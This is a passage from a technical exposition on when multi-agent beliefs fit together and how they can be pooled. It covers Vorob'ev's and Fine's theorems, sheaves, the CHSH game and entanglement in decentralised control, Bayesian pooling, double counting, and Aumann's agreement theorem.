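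The same construction works for any number of agents if the links between them form a tree. Nikolai Vorob'ev settled the general case, for groups of variables of any size, in 1962. Groups are acyclic if they can be arranged in a tree so that the groups containing any given variable form a connected part of it. As Atserias and Kolaitis restate Vorob'ev's theorem, if the groups are acyclic, distributions that agree on every overlap always come from one joint distribution. Otherwise, some distributions agree on every overlap but have no joint distribution.

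The radio teams' three pairs fail the test. In any tree that connects the pairs, one pair sits in the middle, and the other two share a team that the middle pair lacks. Adding a fourth group of all three teams makes the arrangement acyclic, because that group can sit in the middle. The fourth group requires a belief about all three radios together, which the teams did not have.

Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis found the same condition for database tables in 1983, apparently without knowing of Vorob'ev's work. Atserias and Kolaitis prove one theorem that covers both results. They adapt a parity argument to construct conflicts for any cyclic arrangement. In its simplest form, the number of changes between neighbouring bits around a ring is always even, so an odd number of agents in a ring, each holding one bit, cannot all differ from their neighbours.

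Pairwise beliefs around a ring can conflict, but conflicts become less likely as the ring grows, and most large rings have none. If n is odd, neighbours can all differ at a common rate of up to (n − 1)/n, which is 2/3 for three agents and 0.8 for five. For fair bits with these rates picked at random, the beliefs fit together a third of the time in a ring of three, two thirds of the time in a ring of four and 87% of the time in a ring of five.

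The theorem also applies to teams whose members describe the same world separately. Suppose each rescuer has a model of the door and its own signal, and of nothing else. The models overlap only in the door, so they form a star with the door at its centre, and a star is a tree. If the rescuers agree on the prior for the door, a joint distribution always exists, and the formula above gives

$$P(s, o_1, \dots, o_n) = P(s) \prod_{i} P(o_i \mid s)$$

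which makes the door a shared latent cause. Agreement on the prior is thus enough to make these agents' beliefs compatible. It is not enough to determine their pooled belief, since the single relay fits the same separate models.

Conflicts can return if the rescuers also hold beliefs about one another's errors. Suppose every signal is wrong with probability 0.2 and each pair of rescuers believes that its two signals are never both wrong. Five rescuers can all be right if exactly one of them receives a wrong signal each time. Six rescuers cannot all be right, because the probability that at least one signal is wrong would be 6 × 0.2 = 1.2, which is impossible. Checking every group of five would not reveal this conflict.

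### Gluing local descriptions together

Mathematicians study this kind of problem with sheaves. Schmid's research plan, *Applied Sheaf Theory For Multi-agent Artificial Intelligence (Reinforcement Learning) Systems* (2025), first defines a presheaf, which assigns to each region the possible descriptions of that region and a way to restrict a description to a smaller region. A presheaf is a sheaf if descriptions that agree on their overlaps always combine into exactly one description of the whole.

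For a team, the regions are groups of variables. Abramsky and Brandenburger explain that recorded outcomes form a sheaf. If two pairs of teams each write down the channels they saw last night, and their records agree about the team they share, the records combine into one in exactly one way. Probability distributions that agree on their overlaps need not combine, and when they do, there may be more than one way to combine them. The three radio teams' beliefs agree on their overlaps but do not combine at all, while the beliefs of only two pairs combine in many ways. Abramsky and Brandenburger call a joint distribution that reproduces every local one a global section.

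The task is easier when each agent holds one definite value. *6G Reasoning Agent Societies* (2026) uses a sheaf to model a network in which each agent represents its beliefs as a list of numbers. Each agent compares the entries it shares with its neighbours and moves its own towards theirs until no link shows a difference. If the network is connected, all the agents then agree, even if the links form loops, because equality carries over from one link to the next, unlike "always differs from". The procedure makes the agents' beliefs equal but does not pool them.

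Heng (2026), of the company Tote AI, applies the theory to teams of AI agents in *Global Coherence*. The paper considers the map from a global state to the agents' local views. Two problems can arise. Different global states may give the same views, so the team lacks the information to tell them apart. Heng tests this by hiding a deciding event from the agents. There may also be no global state that gives the agents' views, even when those views agree on every overlap.

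Heng's smallest example of the latter has three checks, which require A = B, B = C and A ≠ C. Any two can hold together, but not all three. If the agents have already settled on values, comparing those values exposes the conflict. The conflict stays hidden if they compare only the values each considers possible, which Heng says is what agents usually do.

Translations between formats can fail in the same way. In one example, a design agent converts a beam's length from metres to millimetres, a fabrication agent converts millimetres to inches but divides by 25 instead of 25.4, and a cost agent converts inches back to metres. Each conversion looks plausible on its own, but a one-metre beam comes back as 1.016 metres, so no single beam fits all three records.

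A network of reversible translations is consistent exactly when every loop brings a value back unchanged. There may be an enormous number of loops, but it is enough to choose links that connect all the agents without forming a loop, carry a value along them, and then check each remaining link once. Heng planted 600 single-link errors in twenty networks. Checking individual links caught none, checking all loops of up to three links caught 18%, and checking loops of up to six caught 66%. Checking each remaining link once caught every error, as the theorem guarantees.

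Planted errors do not show how often such conflicts occur in practice. To measure that, Heng used ontologies, which are formal vocabularies that define classes and the relations between them. In an annual evaluation, competing programs match seven ontologies about academic conferences, one pair at a time, by linking terms that mean the same thing. A chain of these "same as" links can start at one term, pass through other ontologies and return to a different term in the first ontology. The chain then makes the two terms equivalent, although every pairwise matching looks one-to-one.

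In 2025, five of the seven programs produced networks with such collisions. In five networks, for example, a chain merged "Author" with "Author of paper" in a single ontology. Checking only loops through three ontologies would have caught 78% of the collisions. Heng repeated the analysis on 45 networks from 2018 to 2024 and found collisions in 23 of them, with at least one in every year.

A collision is a sign that a link may be wrong, but it does not identify which one. For 2025, the hand-made reference matching lacked 41.7% of the links on the suspicious chains, compared with 27.0% of other links. The reference is incomplete, so a link missing from it is not always wrong, but the difference suggests that the suspicious chains tend to contain wrong links.

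Heng then tested language-model agents on 40 matching tasks, each containing a conflict that no single pair of ontologies could reveal. Heng showed one agent all the candidate links and told it the rules about chains and separate terms. In the other arrangements, a separate agent call handled each pair of ontologies and a program merged the results. The table gives the outcomes. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of chosen links that are correct with the share of correct links that the agents found.

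| Arrangement | Tasks with a hidden conflict left | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent sees everything | 0 of 40 | 0.803 |
| Separate views, no check | 9 of 40 | 0.796 |
| Separate views, check on each pair | 9 of 40 | 0.796 |
| Separate views, check on the whole network | 0 of 40 | 0.774 |

The check on each pair found no conflicts, as one would expect when conflicts lie on loops. The network check found all nine, but repairing them lowered accuracy. Heng's program reported each bad chain to every agent with a link on it, and each agent removed its own link, so the team dropped 47 links to fix nine conflicts. Every task was designed to contain a potential conflict, and all the agents used the same model, so the rate of 9 in 40 is weak evidence of how often separate agents produce conflicts on ordinary work.

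### Agents who choose what to measure

In all the examples so far, someone could in principle have observed every variable at once. This is impossible when each agent has to choose one of several measurements, because no record contains the results of the measurements that nobody makes.

The standard example is the CHSH game, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. Two players, Alice and Bob, each receive a question, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and independent of the other's. Each then answers 0 or 1 without communicating. They win if their answers match, except when both questions are 1, when their answers must differ.

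Suppose Alice and Bob agree on a plan beforehand. Let A₀ and A₁ be Alice's answers to questions 0 and 1, and B₀ and B₁ be Bob's. To win every time, they would need A₀ = B₀, A₀ = B₁, A₁ = B₀ and A₁ ≠ B₁. The three equations make all four answers equal, which contradicts the last requirement. They therefore lose on at least one of the four question pairs, so their best winning probability is 3/4, which they can reach by always answering 0.

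*Coordinating Decisions via Quantum Telepathy* (Ding and Jiang, 2024) explains that any strategy based on shared or private randomness is an average over fixed plans, so it cannot do better than the best fixed plan. Players who rely on a shared cause they bring into the game, however complicated, therefore win at most 75% of the time.

Players who share entangled particles can do better. Each player measures one particle of a pair, with the measuring device set to an angle that depends on the question, and answers with the result. For a suitable pair of particles, the results match with probability cos²(θ), where θ is the angle between the two devices. Alice uses 0° for question 0 and 45° for question 1, and Bob uses 22.5° and −22.5°. The devices are 22.5° apart for three of the question pairs, so the answers match with probability 0.854. When both questions are 1, the devices are 67.5° apart,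 and the answers differ with probability 0.854. The players therefore win with probability 0.854 whatever the questions are, and Boris Tsirelson proved that no quantum strategy does better.

Alice's result is 0 half the time whichever angle Bob chooses, so she learns nothing about his question from her particle. This property is called no-signalling. In the terms used for the radio teams, it means that the distributions for different question pairs agree on their overlaps.

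The no-signalling condition allows stronger correlations than quantum theory does. Sandu Popescu and Daniel Rohrlich described an imaginary device, now called a PR box, with one half for each player. Each player enters a question and receives a bit that looks like a fair coin flip, but the two bits always satisfy the rule of the CHSH game. Nobody can build a PR box if quantum theory is correct, because it would exceed Tsirelson's limit.

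| What the players share | Best probability of winning | Joint distribution over all four answers |
|---|---|---|
| A plan and random numbers | 0.75 | always exists |
| Entangled particles | 0.854 | need not exist |
| A PR box | 1 | does not exist |

### Fine's theorem

The table's last column shows whether a shared cause can explain the players' behaviour. Such an explanation is a local hidden variable model of the kind Bell studied, with λ fixed before the questions arrive. The philosopher Arthur Fine proved in 1982 that, in games like this one, such a model exists exactly when one joint distribution over A₀, A₁, B₀ and B₁ reproduces the distribution of answers for every question pair.

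Given such a λ, multiplying the separate responses produces the joint distribution:

$$P(A_0, A_1, B_0, B_1) = \sum_{\lambda} P(\lambda)\, P(A_0 \mid \lambda)\, P(A_1 \mid \lambda)\, P(B_0 \mid \lambda)\, P(B_1 \mid \lambda)$$

Conversely, the complete list (A₀, A₁, B₀, B₁) can itself serve as λ. This is the trivial common cause again, except that the list must now include outcomes for choices that were not made. A shared cause therefore always exists when observations don't depend on a choice, but may not exist when they do.

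Abramsky and Brandenburger extend the theorem to any set of measurements and any rule about which ones can happen together. They prove that a shared cause with separate responses exists exactly when there is a global section. Their definition requires that the distribution of λ does not depend on which measurements the agents choose. Without that condition the theorem would fail, because λ could be the pair of outcomes of the chosen measurements, and even a PR box would have a shared cause.

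They work through a case that quantum particles can produce. Alice's and Bob's answers match with probability 1 for questions (0, 0), 3/4 for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and 1/4 for (1, 1). Players who answered this way would win the CHSH game with probability 13/16, or about 0.81. If the four answers had a joint distribution, A₁ could differ from B₁ only if A₁ differed from B₀, or B₀ from A₀, or A₀ from B₁. These differences have probabilities 1/4, 0 and 1/4, so A₁ and B₁ could differ at most half the time. They differ three-quarters of the time, so no joint distribution exists. The argument is the same as for the radio teams, but on a ring of four variables instead of three.

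### Teams with entangled particles

In a Dec-POMDP, each agent normally chooses its action from its own history alone. Gardiner, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Coordinate via Quantum Entanglement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, rank the resources agents could add by the patterns of joint behaviour each allows. Shared random numbers allow more patterns than no added resource, entangled particles allow more than shared random numbers, and hypothetical no-signalling devices such as PR boxes allow more than entangled particles. Only communication allows every pattern.

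Shared random numbers let a team behave in more ways but do not raise its best possible score. Brandenburger and La Mura (2014) prove this in *Team Decision Problems with Classical and Quantum Signals* for problems in which the same decision point never comes up twice in one course of events, provided that the signals carry no information about the world. The light on the rescuers' radios raised their score only because it gave them information about the world, by showing how their other signals had travelled. Brandenburger and La Mura also construct a problem in which quantum signals help without carrying any such information.

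Gardiner and colleagues trained simulated agents to use entanglement. On the CHSH game, agents won more than 75% of the time in every training run that rewarded some randomness in their choices, whereas three of the runs without that reward got stuck at 75%. In a second task, two routers send customers to servers, and neither router sees the other's customers. At most levels of output, customers waited less under the learned entangled strategies than under the best possible strategies with shared random numbers.

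In Dahia and Szabo's *Quantum Advantage in Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), simulated agents that shared entangled particles approached a win rate of 0.854 on the CHSH game. Control agents with the same kind of quantum circuit but no entanglement did no better than conventional agents, which stayed at or below 0.75. In a coin-collecting game with four agents, however, most kinds of entangled state did no better than no entanglement, and some did worse.

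The CHSH game lasts a single round, but an advantage can persist when a team acts repeatedly. Anantharam (2024) shows this in *Quantum advantage in decentralized control of POMDPs*, using a puzzle called the Mermin–Peres square. At each step, Alice sees a row number and Bob sees a column number, both from 1 to 3. Each then names three numbers, all 1 or −1, whose product must be 1 for Alice and −1 for Bob. The team earns 1 if their numbers match in the cell where the row and column cross, and −1 otherwise.

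No fixed plan can succeed for all nine cells. If one did, Alice and Bob would be reading from a single grid, and the product of all nine numbers would be 1 when calculated row by row but −1 when calculated column by column. *Kochen-Specker Contextuality* (Budroni, Cabello and colleagues, 2023) gives a parity argument for a version of the square in which only one column has product −1. Changing the sign of any entry changes the product of one row and one column, so the number of products equal to −1 is always even and can't be one. Quantum theory still allows nine measurements whose results always have the required products, which is possible because nobody can make all nine at once.

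Anantharam turns the puzzle into a long-running decentralised problem. At every step, whatever the agents have done, each of the nine combinations of row and column has a probability greater than δ of coming next. Without entanglement, any plan for the next step must fail on at least one combination, and failure reduces the reward by 2, so the average reward per step is at most 1 − 2δ, or 0.8 when δ = 0.1. This bound holds even if Alice and Bob share unlimited random numbers and see each other's past observations. With a fresh supply of entangled particles at every step, they receive a reward of 1 every time.

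The advantage of entanglement depends on the agents remaining uncertain about what the other sees. In another of Anantharam's examples, the rewards are the same, but the row and column follow a fixed cycle through all nine combinations. If the starting point is random and the game lasts one round, agents without entanglement average at most 7/9. If the game continues, each agent can work out what the other is seeing within two steps, and from then on both can choose numbers that match, so entanglement adds nothing to the long-run average.

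### What an observation kernel can describe

The definition of a Dec-POMDP allows a PR box. Each agent's action is the input to its half of the box, and its next observation is the bit that comes out. For three of the four joint actions, the kernel gives probability 1/2 to each of the two joint observations with matching bits. For the fourth, it gives probability 1/2 to each of the two with differing bits. These probabilities form a valid kernel, and the model needs only one global state.

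The agents' beliefs also remain compatible as long as every agent knows the model and the joint policy. This does not settle whether agreement theorems still hold for agents with PR boxes. The kernel can also describe stronger connections than a PR box has, such as the rovers' flashlights, where one agent's action changes what the other is likely to see.

No cause that was already fixed when the agents acted, and to which each half of the box responded separately, can explain the bits. A modeller can still make the kernel factorise by letting the new state record both bits, because the transition function may depend on both actions. Given that state, each agent's observation is certain. But the state is set only after both agents have acted, so it is the trivial common cause and would not satisfy Fine's theorem.

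This case does not arise for ordinary software agents. Gardiner and colleagues point out that shared randomness covers everything agents can do without communication or quantum devices. Two copies of a language model may share weights, instructions and a list of random numbers, but all of these are fixed before the questions arrive, so together they make up a λ of the kind Fine's theorem describes. If two such copies won the CHSH game 80% of the time over many rounds, the sensible conclusion would be that they were communicating, or that something in the test let a common input depend on both questions.

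Agents with quantum hardware could be an exception when they have no time to communicate. Ding and Jiang consider a trading firm with a computer at each of two stock exchanges about 56 kilometres apart. Light takes at least 188 microseconds to travel between them, while some trading decisions take only a few. In their simplified example, each computer watches for a sign that two stocks have begun to move in opposite directions. If both see it, the firm wants them to place the same kind of order first, and otherwise different kinds. This is the CHSH game with the winning condition reversed. Entanglement helps only if each computer sees the sign with a probability between about 0.29 and 0.71.

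## Pooling evidence about a shared cause

When agents' observations have a shared latent cause and the agents start from a common prior, a short formula gives the team's pooled belief without requiring them to reveal what they observed. They can still get the wrong answer by counting the same information more than once, which easily happens when they exchange beliefs instead of evidence.

### The pooling formula

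Suppose n agents have made the observations o₁, …, oₙ. By Bayes' rule, the pooled probability of a state s is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of all the observations together in that state. If the state is a shared latent cause, this joint probability is a product with one factor per agent:

$$P(s \mid o_1, \dots, o_n) \propto P(s) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(o_i \mid s)$$

The factor P(oᵢ | s), with the observation fixed and the state varying, is agent i's likelihood. The sign ∝ means the results still need rescaling to add up to 1.

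With two doors, the arithmetic is easier in odds. An even prior is odds of 1 to 1 on the left door. A left signal is four times as probable when the victim is on the left as when the victim is on the right, so it multiplies the odds by 4. Two left signals give 16 to 1, which is the pooled belief of 0.941 that the rescuers would reach by exchanging signals. With a prior of 0.7 on the left door, or odds of 7 to 3, the same signals would give 112 to 3, or 0.974.

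Agents may know one another's beliefs without knowing the evidence behind them. Dietrich (2008), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, shows that the beliefs are enough, provided that the group also knows the prior. Agent i's own belief bᵢ(s) is proportional to P(s) P(oᵢ | s), so dividing it by the prior recovers the likelihood. Substituting this into the formula gives

$$P(s \mid o_1, \dots, o_n) \propto \frac{b_1(s) \cdots b_n(s)}{P(s)^{\,n-1}}$$

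One of Dietrich's examples is a juror who notices a suspicious smile on the defendant's face. The juror may be unable to describe the smile to the others, but can say how probable guilt seemed before and after seeing it. The jury can then use the evidence without hearing about the smile.

The pooled belief depends on people's common prior as well as their individual beliefs. Suppose two jurors each think the defendant guilty with probability 0.75. In Dietrich's calculations, the pooled belief is 0.9 if their common prior was 0.5, because each juror has separate evidence of guilt. If their prior was 0.9, both have seen evidence of innocence, and the pooled belief is 0.5. The usual ways of combining opinions take a weighted average, which would be 0.75 in both cases. Dietrich argues that averaging suits people who interpret the same evidence differently but fails when each person has evidence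 the others lack.

When the members start from different priors, Dietrich divides each member's belief by that member's prior, multiplies these ratios, and multiplies the result by a prior for the group. Suppose one rescuer starts at 0.5 and the other at 0.7, and each receives a left signal. Each signal still multiplies the odds by 4. If the group's prior is the geometric average of their priors, about 0.604, the pooled belief is 0.961. The members cannot determine the group's prior from the evidence, so they have to choose it by some other rule.

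### Counting the prior more than once

Multiplying the rescuers' beliefs without dividing by the prior counts the prior twice, because each belief already includes it. With a prior of 0.7, a rescuer who receives a left signal has a belief of 0.903, or odds of 28 to 3. Multiplying the odds for two such rescuers gives about 87 to 1, or a belief of 0.989, whereas the correct belief is 0.974.

The error is larger when the signals conflict. A left signal and a right signal cancel out, so the pooled belief should return to the prior of 0.7, but multiplying the rescuers' beliefs gives 0.845. The error also grows with the size of the team. If ten rescuers had received no signals and still held the prior, multiplying their beliefs would give a probability of 0.9998 that the victim is on the left.

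If the prior is even, the rescuers can count it any number of times without error, because multiplying by odds of 1 to 1 changes nothing. A designer who tested the method only on problems with even priors would therefore miss the flaw.

The formula is also correct only if the signals are independent given the state. With the single radio relay and an even prior, it gives 0.941 for two left signals instead of the correct 0.8. If ten rescuers each pass on the same relayed message, the formula gives odds of more than a million to 1, when the true odds are still 4 to 1.

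| Two left signals | Prior 0.5 | Prior 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| One rescuer's own belief | 0.8 | 0.903 |
| Correct pooled belief, separate signals | 0.941 | 0.974 |
| Product of the two beliefs | 0.941 | 0.989 |
| Correct pooled belief, single relay | 0.8 | 0.903 |

Dividing by the prior does not help with the relay, because the rescuers' beliefs about the door are the same whether or not their signals are copies. The formula works if the rescuers instead report beliefs about the full shared cause, which is the door and relay together. With an even prior for the door, the prior is 0.4 for "left door, relay working" and 0.1 for "right door, relay garbling". A left signal is certain in both cases and impossible in the other two, so each rescuer's beliefs after hearing it are 0.8 and 0.2. Pooling gives 0.8²/0.4 = 1.6 and 0.2²/0.1 = 0.4, which rescale to 0.8 and 0.2, so the second message correctly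 changes nothing. If the observations are not independent given a state, beliefs about that state alone lack the information needed to pool them.

### Echo chambers and self-doubt

Repeated exchanges make double counting worse. Suppose the two rescuers start with an even prior, each receives a separate left signal, and each multiplies its belief by the one the other sends. After one exchange both beliefs are 0.941, which is correct. If they exchange beliefs again, the odds rise from 16:1 to 256:1 and both beliefs rise to 0.996, although neither rescuer has learned anything new.

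*Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2024) proposes networks of people and AI systems that cooperate by sharing beliefs, with the common parts of their world models as a frame of reference. The proposal uses active inference, a theory in which agents form beliefs and choose actions by minimising a quantity called free energy. For beliefs, this means explaining the observations well while staying as close as possible to the prior.

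Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues (2024), from the same laboratory, then studied how sharing can go wrong. In *Belief sharing*, they simulated agents searching a graph for an object that stays at one location. Each agent knows its own location almost exactly. It sees the object with probability 0.8 when at the object's location, and wrongly sees it with probability 0.2 when elsewhere. At each step, it treats the other agents' current beliefs as further observations.

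In one simulation by Çatal and colleagues, two agents began with a small prior belief that the object was at location 11 or 13, and were kept from moving so that they could not check. They still became increasingly confident that the object was at one of the two. If two agents hold a prior of 0.6 for some possibility and keep multiplying their beliefs without any evidence, those beliefs rise to 0.692, 0.835, 0.962 and 0.998 over four exchanges. Çatal and colleagues call this an echo chamber, and report that agents usually stay in it unless they all change their minds enough at the same time.

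In another simulation, four agents that were free to move all began with a strong belief that the object was at location 1. Each eventually visited location 1 and did not see the object, but they could not rule the location out. A simplified calculation shows why. If an agent begins at 0.9, failing to see the object should reduce its odds from 9:1 to 2.25:1. But if it then multiplies in three teammates' beliefs of 0.9, its odds rise to about 1,640:1. Çatal and colleagues call this self-doubt, because the incoming beliefs outweigh the agent's own observation.

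Their remedy is for each agent to send only the likelihood of its latest observation. The receiver then updates as if it had made that observation itself. When Çatal and colleagues repeated the simulations with this change, both problems disappeared. In the simplified calculation, the agents' shared belief would fall to 0.034 after four visits.

Çatal and colleagues also counted how often pairs of agents found the object, running every combination of starting positions and object location five times. Agents that shared likelihoods did about as well as those that shared beliefs, and both did better than agents that did not communicate. The failures therefore came from starting conditions chosen to produce them, and the study does not show that double counting does much harm in an ordinary search. Sharing likelihoods also does not stop agents from double counting copied evidence. Two rescuers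 on the same relay who exchanged likelihoods would still reach a probability of 0.941 instead of 0.8.

### Keeping track of what the agents have shared

Another remedy is to remember past exchanges. After two rescuers exchange beliefs and both reach odds of 16 to 1, those shared odds serve as the prior in Dietrich's formula. If they exchange beliefs again, they should multiply 16 by 16 and divide by 16, which keeps the odds at 16 to 1.

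A record for each pair of agents is enough when the links between them form a tree, because evidence can reach an agent by only one route. It can fail when the links form a loop. Suppose three rescuers can all talk to one another and only rescuer 1 has a signal, which favours the left door by 4 to 1. Rescuer 1 tells both of the others, and rescuer 2 then passes its new belief to rescuer 3. Rescuers 2 and 3 have never exchanged anything before, so rescuer 3 has nothing to divide out, counts the signal twice and reaches 16 to 1. Similarly, the previous section showed that pairwise beliefs that agree on their overlaps always fit together on a tree but can conflict on a loop.

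The agents could avoid the error by labelling every likelihood with the agent and time it came from, and using each one only once. Each agent would then have to store and forward a growing list, and no agent's evidence would stay private.

### Averaging beliefs over a network

Agents can also combine beliefs without keeping any record, by averaging instead of multiplying. Kayaalp, Bordignon and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed Bayesian Learning of Dynamic States*, study K agents that track a changing state and can each talk only to their neighbours. In their model the agents have no influence on the state, and their observations are independent given the state. At every step, each agent

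- predicts the new state from its old belief and the transition function;
- updates that prediction on its own observation, with the likelihood raised to a power γ;
- exchanges the result with its neighbours and takes a weighted geometric average.

If b̂ₗ is agent l's prediction and cₗₖ is the weight that agent k gives to agent l, the outcome is

$$b_k(s) \propto \prod_{l} \left[ P(o_l \mid s)^{\gamma}\; \hat b_l(s) \right]^{c_{lk}}$$

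The weights add up to 1, and an agent that k cannot hear has weight 0. A prediction shared by all the agents therefore counts exactly once in the average, and agents without new evidence can exchange beliefs forever without becoming more confident. Averaging also dilutes the evidence, because each likelihood counts only fractionally, and the power γ makes up for this. If all the agents can hear each other, with equal weights of 1/K and γ = K, then each likelihood counts exactly once and every agent holds the pooled belief.

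For two rescuers with a prior of 0.7 and two left signals, γ = 2 gives the correct probability of 0.974, whereas γ = 1 gives 0.903. But γ = 2 can make a rescuer overconfident if a message goes missing. With an even prior, a rescuer who receives one left signal and never hears from the colleague assigns a probability of 0.941 instead of the correct 0.8.

In a sparser network, evidence takes time to spread. Suppose three rescuers stand in a line and can talk only to their neighbours. Each rescuer gives each neighbour's belief a weight of 1/3 and its own belief the rest. The prior is even, the state does not change, and only the rescuer at one end receives a left signal, so the pooled belief is 0.8. With γ = 3, the beliefs develop as follows.

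| Exchanges | Rescuer with the signal | Middle rescuer | Rescuer at the far end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.941 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.910 | 0.8 | 0.614 |
| 3 | 0.881 | 0.8 | 0.684 |
| 10 | 0.806 | 0.8 | 0.794 |

At first, the rescuer with the signal is overconfident and the one at the far end knows nothing. Evidence that returns to its source causes no lasting error, because each exchange redistributes a fixed total weight across the network instead of adding to that total.

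If the state changes faster than evidence can cross the network, the agents never catch up with the pooled belief. Kayaalp and colleagues prove that the average gap between the agents' beliefs and the pooled belief stays within a fixed bound in the long run, provided that there is a limit to how informative a single observation can be and that the state's dependence on the distant past fades. The bound is smaller for better-connected networks, and is zero when every agent hears from every other and weights what it hears correctly. It does not depend on the agents' initial beliefs, so the same bound holds even if they start with different ones.

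The bound is less useful when the state rarely changes. All else equal, the bound is five times as large for a victim who switches doors with probability 0.1 at each step as for one who switches with probability 0.5. For a victim who never moves, it gives no limit. In that case, however, earlier work had shown that connected agents all eventually learn the truth if their observations together distinguish the possible states. Agents can also agree without pooling their evidence correctly, so a small gap between their beliefs does not show that those beliefs are close to the pooled one.

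### When the team moves the state

In a Dec-POMDP the agents' actions change the state, so an agent needs to know what every agent did to predict the next state. Suppose a victim who hears a knock at their own door moves behind the other door with probability 0.9. Rescuer 2 believes the victim is behind the left door with probability 0.8 when rescuer 1 knocks on one of the doors. If rescuer 1 knocked on the left door, this probability should fall to 0.08. If rescuer 1 knocked on the right door, it should rise to 0.98. Both figures ignore any information about rescuer 1's signal that rescuer 2 could infer from rescuer 1's choice of door.

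Kayaalp, Ghadieh and Sayed (2023), in *Policy Evaluation in Decentralized POMDPs with Belief Sharing*, adapt the averaging method to this setting. Neighbours tell one another their actions, and each agent averages over the actions it does not know:

$$T_k(s, a_N, s') = \sum_{a_R} T(s, a_N, a_R, s')\; \pi(a_R \mid s)$$

Here a_N stands for the actions agent k knows, a_R for everyone else's actions, and π(a_R | s) for the probability that the others would choose those actions if they were certain that the state was s. To use this formula, an agent must know the full transition function and the other agents' policies, but not the network's layout or how the others' observations work.

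The formula is an approximation because the other agents are usually uncertain of the state. Suppose rescuer 2 does not hear which door rescuer 1 knocked on, but knows that rescuer 1 knocks wherever it thinks the victim is. The formula assumes that rescuer 1 always picks the correct door, and gives a probability of 0.26 that the victim is behind the left door afterwards. If rescuer 2 accounted for rescuer 1's signal being correct only 80% of the time, the probability would be 0.368.

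Kayaalp and colleagues prove that the gap between each agent's belief and the pooled belief still has a long-run bound. The bound contains an extra term for unknown actions, which grows with the number of agents whose actions the least-connected agent does not know. If every agent hears every other agent, with equal weights and γ = K, the gap is again zero. Kayaalp and colleagues chose this method because exact pooling is NP-hard even when the state is fixed and nobody acts, and because the burden of relaying raw data would grow exponentially with the number of steps the data travelled.

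The agents in this study estimate how much reward a fixed joint policy will earn, rather than searching for a good policy. This task is known as policy evaluation. Each agent sees only its own rewards and updates a formula that predicts future reward from its belief. Neighbours exchange the parameters of this formula as well as their beliefs, so each learns about rewards it never receives.

Kayaalp and colleagues tested the method on eight stationary sensors tracking a target, such as a spy drone, on a 10 × 10 grid. A sensor's readings are noisier when the target is further away, and sensors that are far apart do not communicate. Each sensor aims a jamming beam at the square to which it assigns the highest probability, and earns 1 for a hit and 0.2 for a near miss. The target tends to move to nearby squares and away from the sensors' average aim. Every sensor has the correct model of this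 movement.

The sensors' parameters quickly became nearly identical. Their prediction errors were similar to those of a central trainer that had access to every observation and action while the sensors still acted on their own beliefs. A fully centralised version, in which the sensors acted on the pooled belief, had larger errors, but it was evaluating a different policy. The results average only three runs, and prediction error is an indirect measure of how well the sensors pooled their evidence.

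### From evaluating a policy to learning one

Later work from the same laboratory lets the agents improve their policies. In *Multi-agent Off-policy Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Partially Observable Environments* (Zhaikhan and Sayed, 2024), the agents make a series of observations of the current state before each learning step, and exchange beliefs after each observation until their estimates are good enough. They therefore don't need a transition function, but the state must stay the same while they collect the observations.

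*Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Settings under Partially Observable Environments* (Zhaikhan, Khammassi and Sayed, 2025) reduces this to one observation and one exchange per learning step. It too estimates the state without a transition function. Instead, each agent discounts its old belief by raising it to a power 1 − σ before using a new observation. With σ = 0.1, a belief of 0.99 in one of two states shrinks to 0.984, and repeated evidence of the same kind can never add up to more than ten observations' worth. Discounting therefore also limits the damage when agents count the same evidence repeatedly, but they forget sound evidence at the same rate. Kayaalp and colleagues (2022) simulated agents that could not affect the state and found that they tracked it much better with the transition function than with discounting.

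The agents then act as if the most probable state were certain. This simplifies the analysis and hides a side effect of averaging. Because γ is 1 here, the averaged beliefs are less confident than the pooled belief, but raising every likelihood to the same power does not change which state is most probable. Agents that keep only a best guess cannot tell when they are uncertain about the state.

Zhaikhan and colleagues prove that when the state changes slowly, the learned policies come close to those of agents that see the state. If ε measures the rate of change, the long-run probability of a wrong guess is at most about a constant times ε log(1/ε). Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 makes this bound almost seven times smaller.

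They tested the method on a game in which a row of pistons must push a ball to the left. Each piston detects only whether the ball is above itself or an adjacent piston, so one piston alone cannot locate it exactly. If three neighbouring pistons all detect the ball, it must be above the middle one. In tests where the ball's position changed with probability 0.25 or 0.125 per step, the team's estimate was usually right, and most errors came just after the ball moved. Rewards were close to those of agents that saw the ball's position, and the gap between the two methods' estimates was smaller when the probability was 0.125.

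The model in this test treats a piston's failure to detect the ball as uninformative, although it is evidence too. When the ball is above the leftmost piston, only the two leftmost pistons detect it, and their readings fit the second position equally well. The third piston's failure to detect the ball would rule out the second position, but pooling can't recover evidence that an agent's likelihood leaves out.

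## Reaching agreement by exchanging opinions

Agents who know the prior can pool their beliefs with Dietrich's formula if their observations have a shared latent cause. They can also announce their probabilities, each treating the other's announcement as evidence of what the other has seen. If they have a common prior and reason perfectly, they end up with the same opinion, but it can still differ from the pooled belief.

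### Why two people cannot agree to disagree

Two people have common knowledge of a fact if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. A fact becomes common knowledge if, for example, both people watch it happen and see each other watching. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal, even if the two people have different information.

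Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. Aumann shows this with four equally likely states, which can be pictured as drawing a card at random from four cards numbered 1 to 4. Alice learns only whether the number is below 3, and Bob learns only whether it is 4. Each then judges the probability that the card is 1 or 4.

Suppose the card is 1. Alice has narrowed it down to 1 or 2 and gives a probability of 1/2. Bob has narrowed it down to 1, 2 or 3 and gives 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability. But Bob thinks the card might be 3. If it were, Alice could not rule out 4, so she would not know whether Bob's probability was 1/3 or 1. This means the probabilities are not common knowledge, so they can differ.

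Aumann's short proof builds a set of situations. It starts with those Alice considers possible, adds those Bob would consider possible in any of them, then those Alice would consider possible in any of these, and so on until there are no more to add. In the card example, the set contains all four cards. A fact is common knowledge exactly when it holds in every situation in the set.

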